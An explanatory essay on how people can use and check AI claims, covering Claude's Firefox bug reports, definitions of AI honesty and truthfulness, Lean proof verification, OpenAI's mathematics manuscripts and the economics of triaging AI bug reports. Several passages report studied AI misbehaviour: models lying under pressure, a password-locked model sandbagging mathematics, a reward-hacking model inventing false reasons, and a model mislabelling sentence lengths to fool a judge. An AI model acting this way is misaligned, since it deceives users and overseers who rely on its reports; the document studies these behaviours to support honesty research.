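# Using imperfectly reliable AI testimony when its claims can be independently checked

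## What is the difference between believing an AI and following up what it says?

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean a statement that someone accepts, or declines to accept, on another's word. Language models, the AI systems that write text in answer to a request, produce a lot of it. They report software bugs, describe work they have just finished and give reasons for what they did. Some of these statements are mistaken, and some contradict what the same model says in other circumstances. A person who receives such a statement can believe it, which means acting on it without checking it, or follow it up, which means using it to decide where to look and then acting on what they find.

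A case from early 2026 shows the difference. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 search the source code of Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. After about twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free error in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. This error occurs when a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what is stored there next may be able to overwrite data. An Anthropic researcher tested the bug in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the latest release of Firefox and confirmed that it was real. Two colleagues also confirmed it before the team filed a report with Mozilla.

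Claude's report directed attention to one spot in a project that eventually scanned nearly 6,000 files, more code than anyone can read with equal care. The evidence came from the virtual machine, which would have shown the same thing if the tip had come from a student or a rival browser maker. That evidence was independent because its soundness did not depend on the AI's word. Mozilla's engineers could then repeat the test themselves. SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI* quotes Mozilla as saying that the reports came with minimal test cases, which "allowed our security team to quickly verify and reproduce each issue".

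The researcher still has to trust the virtual machine and the interpretation of the crash, and the AI influences which parts of the code get a second look. But nobody had to decide whether Claude was a reliable source.

### Honesty, truthfulness and partial honesty

People who worry about AI testimony often run together two different virtues. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate them with three conditions, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

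- An AI is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

An AI that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, because it states S only if it believes S, and believes S only if S is true. But honesty doesn't protect the listener when the AI's beliefs are false. An honest AI that misreads a line of code will sincerely report a flaw that isn't there. Evans and colleagues also point out that if training rewards an AI both for never contradicting its beliefs and for stating some falsehood, the AI can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Partly for this reason, they prefer to hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. An outsider can check a statement against the world without knowing what the AI believes, as the researcher with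 the virtual machine did.

What an AI believes is hard to settle anyway. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. They put a question to the model in a situation that favours a false answer, ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and count a lie where the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral ones. (By this measure ten prominent models of early 2025 lied in between 27% and 63% of the examples.)

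A model that passes the neutral questions but fails under pressure is partially honest, meaning that it tells the truth as it believes it on some questions or occasions but not on others. For *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a set of multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, answered correctly when the request was neutral and incorrectly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. The set illustrates partial honesty but does not measure how common it is, because the researchers selected the questions for this behaviour and forced the model to pick an option where it would often have refused.

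What an AI leaves out also matters, but Ren and colleagues score only outright falsehoods, and an AI that finds a flaw and doesn't report it breaks none of the three conditions above. Evans and colleagues point out that an AI with no beliefs that never says anything satisfies all three.

Even the people who train a model to give wrong answers may be unable to tell for certain whether it is lying or mistaken. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Claude to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to establish whether it knew that its bad answers were bad. When they had the model continue the conversation after each solution, the continuation included an admission of error after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones. From this and other evidence, they judged it likely but not certain that the model generally recognised its wrong answers as false.

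A programmer with a bug report has much less evidence about whether the AI is lying or mistaken, and usually doesn't need to know. A false report wastes the same amount of time whether the AI misread the code or made the flaw up, and a true report from an AI that often lies still leads to a real bug. The distinction starts to matter when someone uses the checked claims to judge the unchecked ones. If the AI makes honest errors, the unchecked claims probably contain similar ones, but an AI that lies may have lied only in the claims that nobody has checked.

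### What a check looks like for different claims

How much a person can learn by following up on an AI's claim depends on what kind of claim it is. Most claims fall into four kinds.

**"Here is a flaw."** An AI that says this is claiming that a flaw exists at a particular place, so one good demonstration can settle it. In the Firefox case, the checker ran an input and watched for the fault. With a contract, the checker would read the clause, and with a set of accounts, redo the sum. A finding is a specific claim that something is the case, offered for a person to confirm. Anthropic advises anyone who submits AI-generated bug findings to include the three things Mozilla's team found most useful: a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept (a worked demonstration of the flaw) and a candidate patch. A failed demonstration is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the flaw may be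 real but only appear in a setup different from the checker's.

**"There are no flaws."** A clean report is a statement that the AI found no problem, or no further problem. One real flaw would refute the claim that there are none, but no single test can confirm it. Confirming it directly would mean searching the whole program again, which is the work the AI was meant to save. The checker can instead give the AI code with known flaws and count how many it reports. Anthropic did something similar before looking for new bugs. It asked Claude to find old, published vulnerabilities in earlier versions of Firefox, and Claude reproduced a high percentage of them. Anthropic could not tell how well this measured Claude's ability to find flaws, because Claude's training data might have contained some of those vulnerabilities.

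When an AI says "I did this task," the checker can compare the claim with the product or with a record of the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method that trains models to report where they broke instructions or took shortcuts. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives an example that any reader could check. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the letter and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its real length. The automated judge that graded the answers was poor at counting and accepted labels like these. A person can count the words in a minute, and the model admitted in its confession that it had missed the target. Other claims, such as "I ran the tests before I sent you this," leave no trace in the product, so the checker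 needs a log that the AI could not have edited.

When an AI explains why it acted, its claim is about something inside itself, so a checker can't confirm it by re-examining the output and usually has no log to consult. Wang and colleagues examined a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit many invented quirks in the systems that score AI answers. One quirk was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where it did not belong. The training also taught the model to hide its aim, so it made up reasons for the chocolate. A checker who did not know this history could still test those reasons by changing the request. If the model said that chocolate balanced the chilli, the checker could ask for a dish without chilli. If the chocolate still appeared, the stated reason would be at best incomplete. If it disappeared, the explanation would have passed one test but would not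 be proven. Wang and colleagues were unsure how well the model understood its own goals, so even a sincere answer might have been wrong.

### Counting what the checks turn up

A few of the numbers that checking produces are easy to confuse. The figures below are invented. Suppose an AI gives a programmer 100 findings about a program, 30 of them true, and the programmer spends half an hour checking each one.

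| | Programmer confirms | Programmer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True findings | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| False findings | 4 | 66 | 70 |
| All findings | 33 | 67 | 100 |

The hit rate, which other fields call precision, is the share of the AI's findings that prove true on checking. Here it is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Coverage, which other fields call recall, is the share of the real problems that the AI reports. If the program contains 50 flaws, the AI has reported 30 of them and its coverage is 60%. The other 20 are not in the table and would not be in the programmer's notes either. Coverage is much harder to measure than hit rate because, for most real programs, nobody knows the total number of flaws.

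Checking cost is the human time and money needed to decide whether one finding is true. At half an hour each, the pile takes 50 hours, or about an hour and three quarters for every real flaw that the programmer confirms. (Whether that is a good bargain depends on what a confirmed flaw is worth.)

The 4 in the table are false acceptances, which are false findings that the checker wrongly confirms. The programmer cannot tell that they are false, so the programmer's records show 33 confirmed flaws and a hit rate of 33%, slightly above the true rate of 30%. Believing all 100 findings would have produced 70 errors. Following up avoided most of them, but it took 50 hours and led the programmer to discard one real flaw. The quality of the final list now depends largely on how good the programmer is at checking.

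A hit rate depends on what counts as a hit. Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, and the work yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. If only high-severity vulnerabilities count, the rate is about 13%; if any vulnerability counts, it is about 20%. But Mozilla had invited Anthropic to send its findings in bulk, including crashes that might have no bearing on security. Mozilla fixed most of the issues in its next release, with fixes for the rest to follow, so if any bug worth fixing counts, the rate is several times higher.

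Hit rate and coverage can also move in opposite directions. An AI that reports only the flaws it is surest of will tend to have a high hit rate and low coverage, and so will one that deliberately withholds the most serious flaw it found. Evans and colleagues allow for this when they say that developers should try to raise both the probability that what an AI states is true and the probability that it would state whatever is true if someone asked.

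### Where the disagreement lies

Safety researchers differ over how much to expect from claims that people can check. Wang and colleagues write that honesty work is "most critical in settings where humans cannot themselves verify correctness", such as questioning a model about hidden goals or finding flaws in complex outputs. Someone who can test a claim has less need of an honest AI to make it. Barak and colleagues expect a good deal from testable claims. They liken a confession to a call to an anonymous tip line, and argue that checking one fault the model has admitted takes less work than searching an answer for everything that might be wrong with it. The two groups are partly discussing different claims. The tip-line argument applies when an AI reports a flaw, and is much weaker when the AI says there are none or explains its own motives. It remains unclear how much of what people most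 need to learn from an AI they will be able to test, and whether that share will shrink as the systems take on work that fewer people understand.

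## Why can a check stand in for trust?

Finding the Firefox bug required searching a huge body of code, but one test was enough to confirm it. Many problems have answers that are similarly hard to find but easy to confirm. Someone who has such an answer can give it to a stranger who has no reason to trust them, because the stranger can check it.

Factoring a small number shows how a check can stand in for trust. Suppose a person wants to write 8,633 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. They could divide it by each prime number in turn. The first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, all leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, goes in exactly 97 times. If an AI gives them "89 times 97", they only need to multiply, since 89 × 100 is 8,900, 89 × 3 is 267, and 8,900 − 267 is 8,633. This confirms the answer whether the AI worked out the factors, guessed them or copied them from somewhere. If the AI had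 answered "83 times 103", the product would have been 8,549 and the person would have rejected the answer.

The gap between the work of checking a factorization and the work of finding one grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two ten-digit primes by the school method takes 100 single-digit products, but recovering them by trial division takes tens or hundreds of millions of divisions. Better methods exist, but no known method is fast on an ordinary computer when the number has many hundreds of digits.

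The asymmetry fails in several ways. If the AI says that 8,641 has no factors, there is nothing to multiply, and the obvious check is to repeat all 24 divisions. (Mathematicians know shorter proofs that a number is prime, and the AI could supply one. There is usually nothing comparable for the claim that a program has no flaws.)

A check also fails to stand in for trust when the answer is a long argument. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that correctness in such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts the company thought at least five of its attempts were likely correct, but it no longer believed that one it had been confident about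 was correct.

A check can also succeed while missing the claim people care about. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Checking the solutions line by line would not have exposed the mistake, which was the claim that the problems were unsolved.

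### How much trust does each kind of check leave?

A check replaces trust in the AI with trust in something else, and how much trust that deserves varies from check to check. The table orders the checks by how much they leave to take on faith, from least to most.

| Kind of check | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The checking program, its basic axioms, and the translation of the claim into formal language |
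| A test the checker runs | The equipment, and the assumption that the test bears on the claim |
| Comparison with a record | The accuracy and completeness of the record, and that the AI could not alter it |
| Expert judgement | The expert's skill, attention and independence |
| No check | The AI |

The order is only a rule of thumb. A careless test can be worth less than a good expert's opinion, and a check high in the table may not address the question. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof that a machine can re-check. OpenAI said in its press release that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. The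 press release could be wrong even if the formal proofs are flawless, because only a comparison with the literature can show who had an idea first.

### What does a proof assistant verify?

Mathematics offers the strongest check because a computer can carry it out. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. An author can leave a gap by typing the keyword "sorry", so a complete proof must not contain it. The proof must also add no axioms of its own.

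The kernel applies the same rules to a proof from a famous mathematician and a proof from an unreliable model. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues propose formal proof as a way around the unreliability that limits what language models can do for mathematicians, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. If a model produces a thousand bad proofs, rejecting them takes only computer time.

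The kernel checks the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement matches what people meant. Small conventions can change the meaning. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Anyone who declares *a* and *b* as natural numbers can therefore prove that *a* − *b* is never negative, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though the claim is false of ordinary subtraction.

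Checking the statement can take far less work than checking the proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics rest on sound mathematics. At first outsiders could not tell what OpenAI was claiming, and the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complained that the press release didn't explain what "existence" of the theory meant. OpenAI had asked five outside physicists to assess the work, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean code matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but added that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They could accept the result without fully understanding the proof because Lean's kernel had checked the steps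 of the argument. Other people still had to trust the physicists' reading of the formal statement.

A second gap opens when an AI writes a proof in English and then translates it into Lean, because Lean checks only the translation, which may differ from the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. It is true, because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They wrote a bad proof that factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead. At *x* = 0 the original expression is 1, but the bad factorisation gives −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to write the bad proof in Lean, it corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded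 that the English version was sound.

The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that loop tests whether the reasoning still matches the original, so the two are likely to diverge. If the original is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found such departures in OpenAI's best-known result, its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. In one lemma, the paper controls a quantity with four extra derivatives where the Lean code needs five, so the code proves something weaker than the paper states. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s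 approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check is still enough for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its lemmas needs some other check.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no computer can do for every program. Their claim is about all possible texts, so it doesn't establish how hard the comparison is for an ordinary paper, though they describe the checks they did by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

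### What happened to the 722 manuscripts?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, so readers could compare results that had passed the strongest check with those that had not.

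OpenAI made its first corrections to its 722 mathematics manuscripts less than a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting or clarifying some claims. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites Scientific American as saying that experts found it.

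Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is a little over 2%, but this is not an error rate, because nobody had read most of the others closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. These forecasts and partial readings by outside mathematicians fall well short of confirming the collection.

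The manuscripts without Lean proofs take longer to check than to produce, the reverse of the usual pattern. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, whereas experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Poor writing made checking even harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Experts would then have started with the manuscripts that are easiest to check and had less to take on at once.

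### Can an AI find the mistakes in published papers?

Lean cannot check most research, so a reader who suspects an error has to use weaker checks. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI could identify possible errors. They had GPT-5 read papers from three leading AI research outlets and flag objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. GPT-5 then made a second pass to remove flags that looked false.

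The hit rate comes from 60 papers drawn at random from those in which the system had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result or mislead a typical reader. The system had raised 316 flags in these papers, and human reviewers confirmed 263 of them, a hit rate of 83.2%. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the reviewers judged 86 to be substantive. Counting only those as hits, the rate is 27%.

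To measure coverage, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that some of its members had helped write. The system found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an earlier test in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. The two tests used different errors, so we can't infer much about progress from their similar rates.

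The 83% deserves some caution because the reviewers were the study's authors, who had built the system, and all 60 papers already had a flag for a serious mistake. The rate might be different in papers that looked cleaner. The study's headline figure of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers is a count of flags, some of them false. If both measured rates held for the whole sample, about 3.9 of those flags would be real and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes.

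Different flags needed different checks. In one, the AI reported that a paper gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table, which a reviewer could check by looking at both. In another, the AI objected to one step in the proof of a theorem that a certain way of summarising networks never gives two different networks the same summary. The reviewer built two tiny networks, one with the values 0 and 2 and the other with 1 and 3, and calculated that both received the summary {0, 1, 2, 3}. This showed that the theorem itself was false, and anyone can repeat the calculation without knowing that an AI prompted it.

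Some false flags were just as easy to dismiss. The software that converted the papers to text had dropped a square root from one formula, and the AI reported the garbled formula as the paper's mistake. Dismissing others required knowledge of the field, so readers of the study have to rely on the reviewers for those. Running the system cost less than 50 cents a paper, but that excludes the researchers' time.

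### How much does full honesty add?

Even an honest AI makes mistakes, so a careful user would run the same checks on its important claims as on a dishonest AI's. Full honesty therefore adds little when those checks take little effort.

When claims can be checked independently, an AI's honesty saves only the effort of checking claims it knew to be false. That effort is a few seconds for a factorisation and some computer time for a Lean proof, but it could be months of an expert's work for a long proof in English. Full honesty is therefore worth much more for long English proofs, even though the expert would still have to read the honest AI's proofs.

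This argument depends on lies and mistakes being equally likely to fail the check, and they may not be. An AI that formalises a theorem carelessly will sometimes get the statement wrong, often in ways that look odd to a reader. A dishonest AI could choose a statement that reads like the theorem but is easier to prove. The kernel would accept both proofs, so only people comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem could catch the error. The check takes little effort only if that comparison does too, and the comparison is the part a dishonest AI has most reason to make difficult.

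An honest AI can also help people decide what to check first. If the model that produced the 722 manuscripts could accurately report which proofs it was least sure of, mathematicians would at least know which to read first.

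## How often must an AI's findings be right for checking to pay?

Every check of an AI's finding takes effort, but the checker benefits only when the finding is real. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right, how much effort a check takes and how valuable a confirmed flaw is.

### The value of a pile of findings

Suppose a program contains N real flaws and an AI's coverage is r, so it makes N·r true findings. If its hit rate is p, it makes N·r/p findings in total, of which N·r·(1 − p)/p are false. In the earlier example of the programmer with 100 findings, N was 50, r was 60% and p was 30%.

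A person who checks the whole pile faces one gain and two costs:

- They confirm a share s of the true findings, and each confirmed flaw is worth V (after subtracting the cost of fixing it). The gain is N·r·sV.
- Each check costs c, so the checking bill is N·r·c/p.
- They wrongly confirm a share f of the false findings, and each false acceptance does harm H, for example through a needless patch that breaks something. The total harm is N·r·fH(1 − p)/p.

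Subtracting the costs from the gain gives

**Net value = N·r·[sV − c/p − fH(1 − p)/p]**

Checking breaks even when the bracket is zero. Multiplying the bracket by p gives sVp − c − fH + fHp = 0, and solving for p gives

**Break-even hit rate = (c + fH)/(sV + fH)**

In an example with invented figures, a confirmed flaw is worth $5,000 and a check costs $400. A perfect checker confirms every true finding and no false ones, so s is 1, f is 0 and the break-even hit rate is 400/5,000, or 8%. If the checker instead confirms only 90% of true findings and wrongly accepts 5% of false ones, and each wrongly accepted finding does $2,000 of harm, the break-even rate rises to 500/4,600, or about 11%.

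N and r have dropped out of the break-even rate. Coverage affects how much the checker gains or loses, but it can't turn a losing pile into a winning one. (A large fixed cost, such as an expensive scan, would bring N and r back in, because the confirmed flaws would have to pay for that too.)

The next table keeps the invented figures and the perfect checker and varies the hit rate.

| Hit rate | Checks per real flaw | Checking cost per real flaw | Net value per real flaw |
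|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $400 | $4,600 |
| 50% | 2 | $800 | $4,200 |
| 20% | 5 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 10% | 10 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 8% | 12.5 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 5% | 20 | $8,000 | −$3,000 |

Checking costs only $400 more per real flaw found when half of an AI's reports are right than when all of them are. But if the share that are right falls from 10% to 5%, the cost rises by $4,000 per real flaw, because finding each one takes an average of 20 checks instead of 10.

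Coverage can matter more than hit rate when the hit rate is well above break-even. Suppose a partly honest AI reports 80% of the flaws in a program, and half of its findings are true. Its value is 0.8 × (5,000 − 800), or $3,360 per flaw in the program. That is 73% of the $4,600 per flaw that a source would be worth if it reported every flaw and was never wrong, but people still checked its findings. Raising the AI's coverage to 100% would add $840 per flaw, compared with $320 for raising its hit rate to 100%. These figures treat all flaws as equally valuable to find, so they understate the loss if the AI omits the worst ones.

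The result also depends on how strict the checker is. A software maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland says they trusted too many reports, suffered for it, and now prefer to push back too hard. Greater strictness lowers f, but it usually lowers s as well. If it cuts false acceptances from 5% to 1% and confirmed true findings from 90% to 80%, the checker loses $500 per true finding and saves $80 per false one, so the extra strictness pays only if there are more than about six false findings for every true one. A maintainer who receives mostly false findings has good reason to be strict, but one whose reports are right half the time would lose money by being equally strict.

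### What does one check cost?

Contrast Security, a company that sells a rival kind of security tool, made an estimate that software developers have since quoted. For Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, its staff ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 over a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast assumed that an engineer paid $72 an hour would need 30 minutes for each, which comes to $36 per finding and about $128,000 in all. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, repeats the figure in a set of slides from October. (Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a file-transfer tool with billions of installations.)

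The $128,000 is a vendor's estimate, and the 30 minutes is an assumption. Contrast compares the total with the scanning fee, which may make it sound worse than it is. It is more useful to compare it with the value of the real flaws found. If each real flaw were worth the invented $5,000, 26 of them among the 3,560 findings, a hit rate of 0.7%, would cover the whole cost. Contrast calls the vast majority of the findings noise but gives no hit rate for this scan, so we can't tell whether checking would have paid.

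People who receive reports give a wide range of times for handling one. According to *Agents vs. agents*, a senior engineer at the software company Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At curl, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), three or four people each spend between 30 minutes and three hours. That makes 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or $108 to $864 at Contrast's hourly rate. April 2026 guidance from the open-source foundation CNCF gives "hours to days". These are all rough estimates by people who do the work, and none of the sources describes timing it.

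Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, estimate the checking cost per vulnerability by dividing the cost of checking one report by the hit rate. For the 112 Firefox reports that yielded 22 vulnerabilities, they assume half an hour to two hours per report at $100 to $250 an hour, which gives $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. The hit rate is the same throughout, so the tenfold spread comes entirely from uncertainty about checking time and hourly rates.

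The cost of checking also varies between kinds of report, so a single figure for c is too simple. A reader can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly, but according to Stenberg's slides, higher-quality reports take more time. If c₁ is the cost of checking a true finding and c₀ is the cost of dismissing a false one, the break-even hit rate with a perfect checker is c₀/(V − c₁ + c₀). With V still at $5,000 and c₁ at $400, break-even is about 1% if dismissing a false finding costs $50, but about 15% if the false findings are so plausible that each takes $800 of work. So if an AI gets better at writing reports but its hit rate doesn't improve, its findings can become less worth checking.

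### Letting another AI read the pile first

A cheap AI filter can make checking pay when checking every finding would lose money. If 1,000 findings have a hit rate of 5%, 50 are true. On the invented figures, checking them all costs $400,000 and yields $250,000, a loss of $150,000. Suppose an AI filter costs $2 per finding, passes 90% of the true findings and lets through 20% of the false ones. A person then checks 235 findings for $94,000 and confirms 45 of them, worth $225,000. After subtracting $2,000 for the filter, the gain is $129,000.

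The same filter would lose money if the AI's hit rate were 50%. On 1,000 findings, it would save $180,000 in checking but discard 50 real flaws worth $250,000 in total. With these figures, filtering pays only when the hit rate is below about 41%.

Elastic built a filter that runs at roughly this price. Its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports of flaws, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An AI pipeline assesses each report that passes an earlier screen, typically for about $2, and sometimes tries to reproduce the flaw. On 764 old reports with known outcomes, its assessments matched the decisions of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. Five rounds of adjustment on a sample of 300 reports raised the filter's hit rate, measured against the engineers' past decisions, from 52% to 68%.

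These results don't include the share of real flaws that the filter rejects, which matters most for the calculation above. If most reports are bad, a filter can match people's decisions most of the time by rejecting nearly everything. An engineer at Elastic still decides every case, so the filter shortens checks instead of replacing them. Elastic also found that in more than 30% of analyses, early versions of the filter repeated a report's wording without verifying it.

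Contrast's test of filters was less encouraging. When Claude judged 523 of its own findings, it confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9%, but Contrast's engineers found that half of the surviving findings were false. A 50% hit rate would be well above break-even on the invented figures, but nobody knows how many real flaws the panel discarded.

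### Duplicates and flaws that run out

The formula assumes that every confirmed flaw is new. Stenberg's slides list duplicates as a growing problem, because several people run the same tools on the same code. A duplicate counts as a true finding in the hit rate but adds no value, since a flaw only needs to be fixed once. If half of the true findings are duplicates and each still takes a full check, the average value of a true finding halves and the break-even hit rate doubles from 8% to 16%.

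Fixing the flaws a scanner finds also lowers its hit rate on later passes, even if the scanner doesn't change. Suppose it finds 80% of the flaws present and raises the same 40 false alarms on every pass. In a program with 50 flaws, the first pass gives 40 true findings out of 80, a hit rate of 50%. The developers fix those 40, leaving 10. The second pass finds 8 of them among 48 findings, a hit rate of 17%. By the third pass only 2 flaws remain, the scanner finds 1.6 of them on average, and the hit rate is about 4%, below break-even. The developers can prevent much of this drop by keeping a list of the false alarms they have already dismissed.

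This example is generous, since the flaws that survive a scan are probably harder to find than the ones it caught. They may also matter less. According to Stenberg's slides, new findings tend to be less serious, which lowers V as well as p.

### When there isn't time to check everything

So far we have assumed that each check costs a fixed sum and that the checker can always buy another hour. Most projects can't, and when the hours are fixed, checking one finding means giving up the value of the best finding left unchecked.

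A team that has ten hours a week for checking and needs two hours per check can check five findings a week. If experienced researchers send it five a week, 20% of them true, it confirms one flaw a week on average. Suppose someone then starts sending it 20 AI findings a week, 10% of them true. That rate is above the 8% break-even, so the AI findings would be worth checking if the team had spare time, but it has none. If it can't tell the two sources apart and picks at random from the 25 findings, on average only 12% of those it checks are true, and it confirms 0.6 flaws a week instead of one, a 40% drop.

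If the team can tell the sources apart, it should rank findings by expected value per hour of checking and check them in that order. In this example, it would ignore the AI findings. They would have to be right at least 20% of the time to be worth checking, because that is the hit rate of the findings they would displace. CNCF recommends a rough version of this ranking that gives low priority to reports without a working demonstration.

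The curl team is severely short of time. Stenberg reported on his blog in the first half of 2026 that more than one security report was arriving per day, double the rate of 2025, and that a backlog grew whenever the team fell behind that pace. At his earlier estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, seven reports a week need 10.5 to 84 hours of work. Some members of the team might have three hours a week for curl. The project eventually refused all vulnerability reports for the month of July.

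### Who pays for the false findings?

People who run a scanner on their own code pay for both the scan and the checks, so they have a reason to stop when too few of the findings are right. They lose that reason if they send the findings to someone else to check, because they then pay only for the scan. In the Contrast scan, each finding cost about nine cents to produce and an estimated $36 to check.

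Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for a confirmed flaw and a report costs the sender $1 to generate and submit. That reward is realistic, since by July 2025 curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 real flaws, or about $1,100 each. The sender breaks even when one report in a thousand is true. After paying the bounty, the receiver keeps $4,000 of each flaw's $5,000 value, so at $400 a check it breaks even when one report in ten is true. At hit rates between 0.1% and 10%, the sender makes money while the receiver loses it. At 2%, for example, 100 reports earn the sender $1,900 and leave the receiver with a net loss of $32,000.

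In CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*, Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at the internet company Cloudflare, says a tendency to report speculative flaws is reasonable in a tool for exploring code but "ruinous" in a triage queue, where people must review and dismiss each one. A researcher who filters the output before sending anything can work with a low hit rate, but the unfiltered output can overwhelm a maintainer.

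Stenberg thought in 2025 that many senders believed they were helping. They couldn't see how much work it took to check what they sent, and nothing in the system made them do any of that work.

### Changing the terms

**Deposits** make false reports expensive for the sender. If the sender in the example lost a $100 deposit on every false report, their break-even would rise from 0.1% to about 9%, close to the receiver's 10%. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a real scheme on a bounty platform and uses a $100 deposit as its example. Cantina refunds the deposit for valid reports and for invalid ones made in good faith, and keeps it for spam, low-effort AI reports and deliberately exaggerated severity. This protects honest researchers but weakens the deterrent. If the sender lost the deposit on only one false report in four, their break-even would be about 2.5%. Someone also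 has to decide which reports were made in good faith.

The Ethereum Foundation, which runs a bug bounty for the Ethereum blockchain's software, instead charges a small nonrefundable fee on every submission. That avoids arguments about good faith, but researchers pay the fee even when their reports are true. The foundation destroys the fee, so the money doesn't go towards checking.

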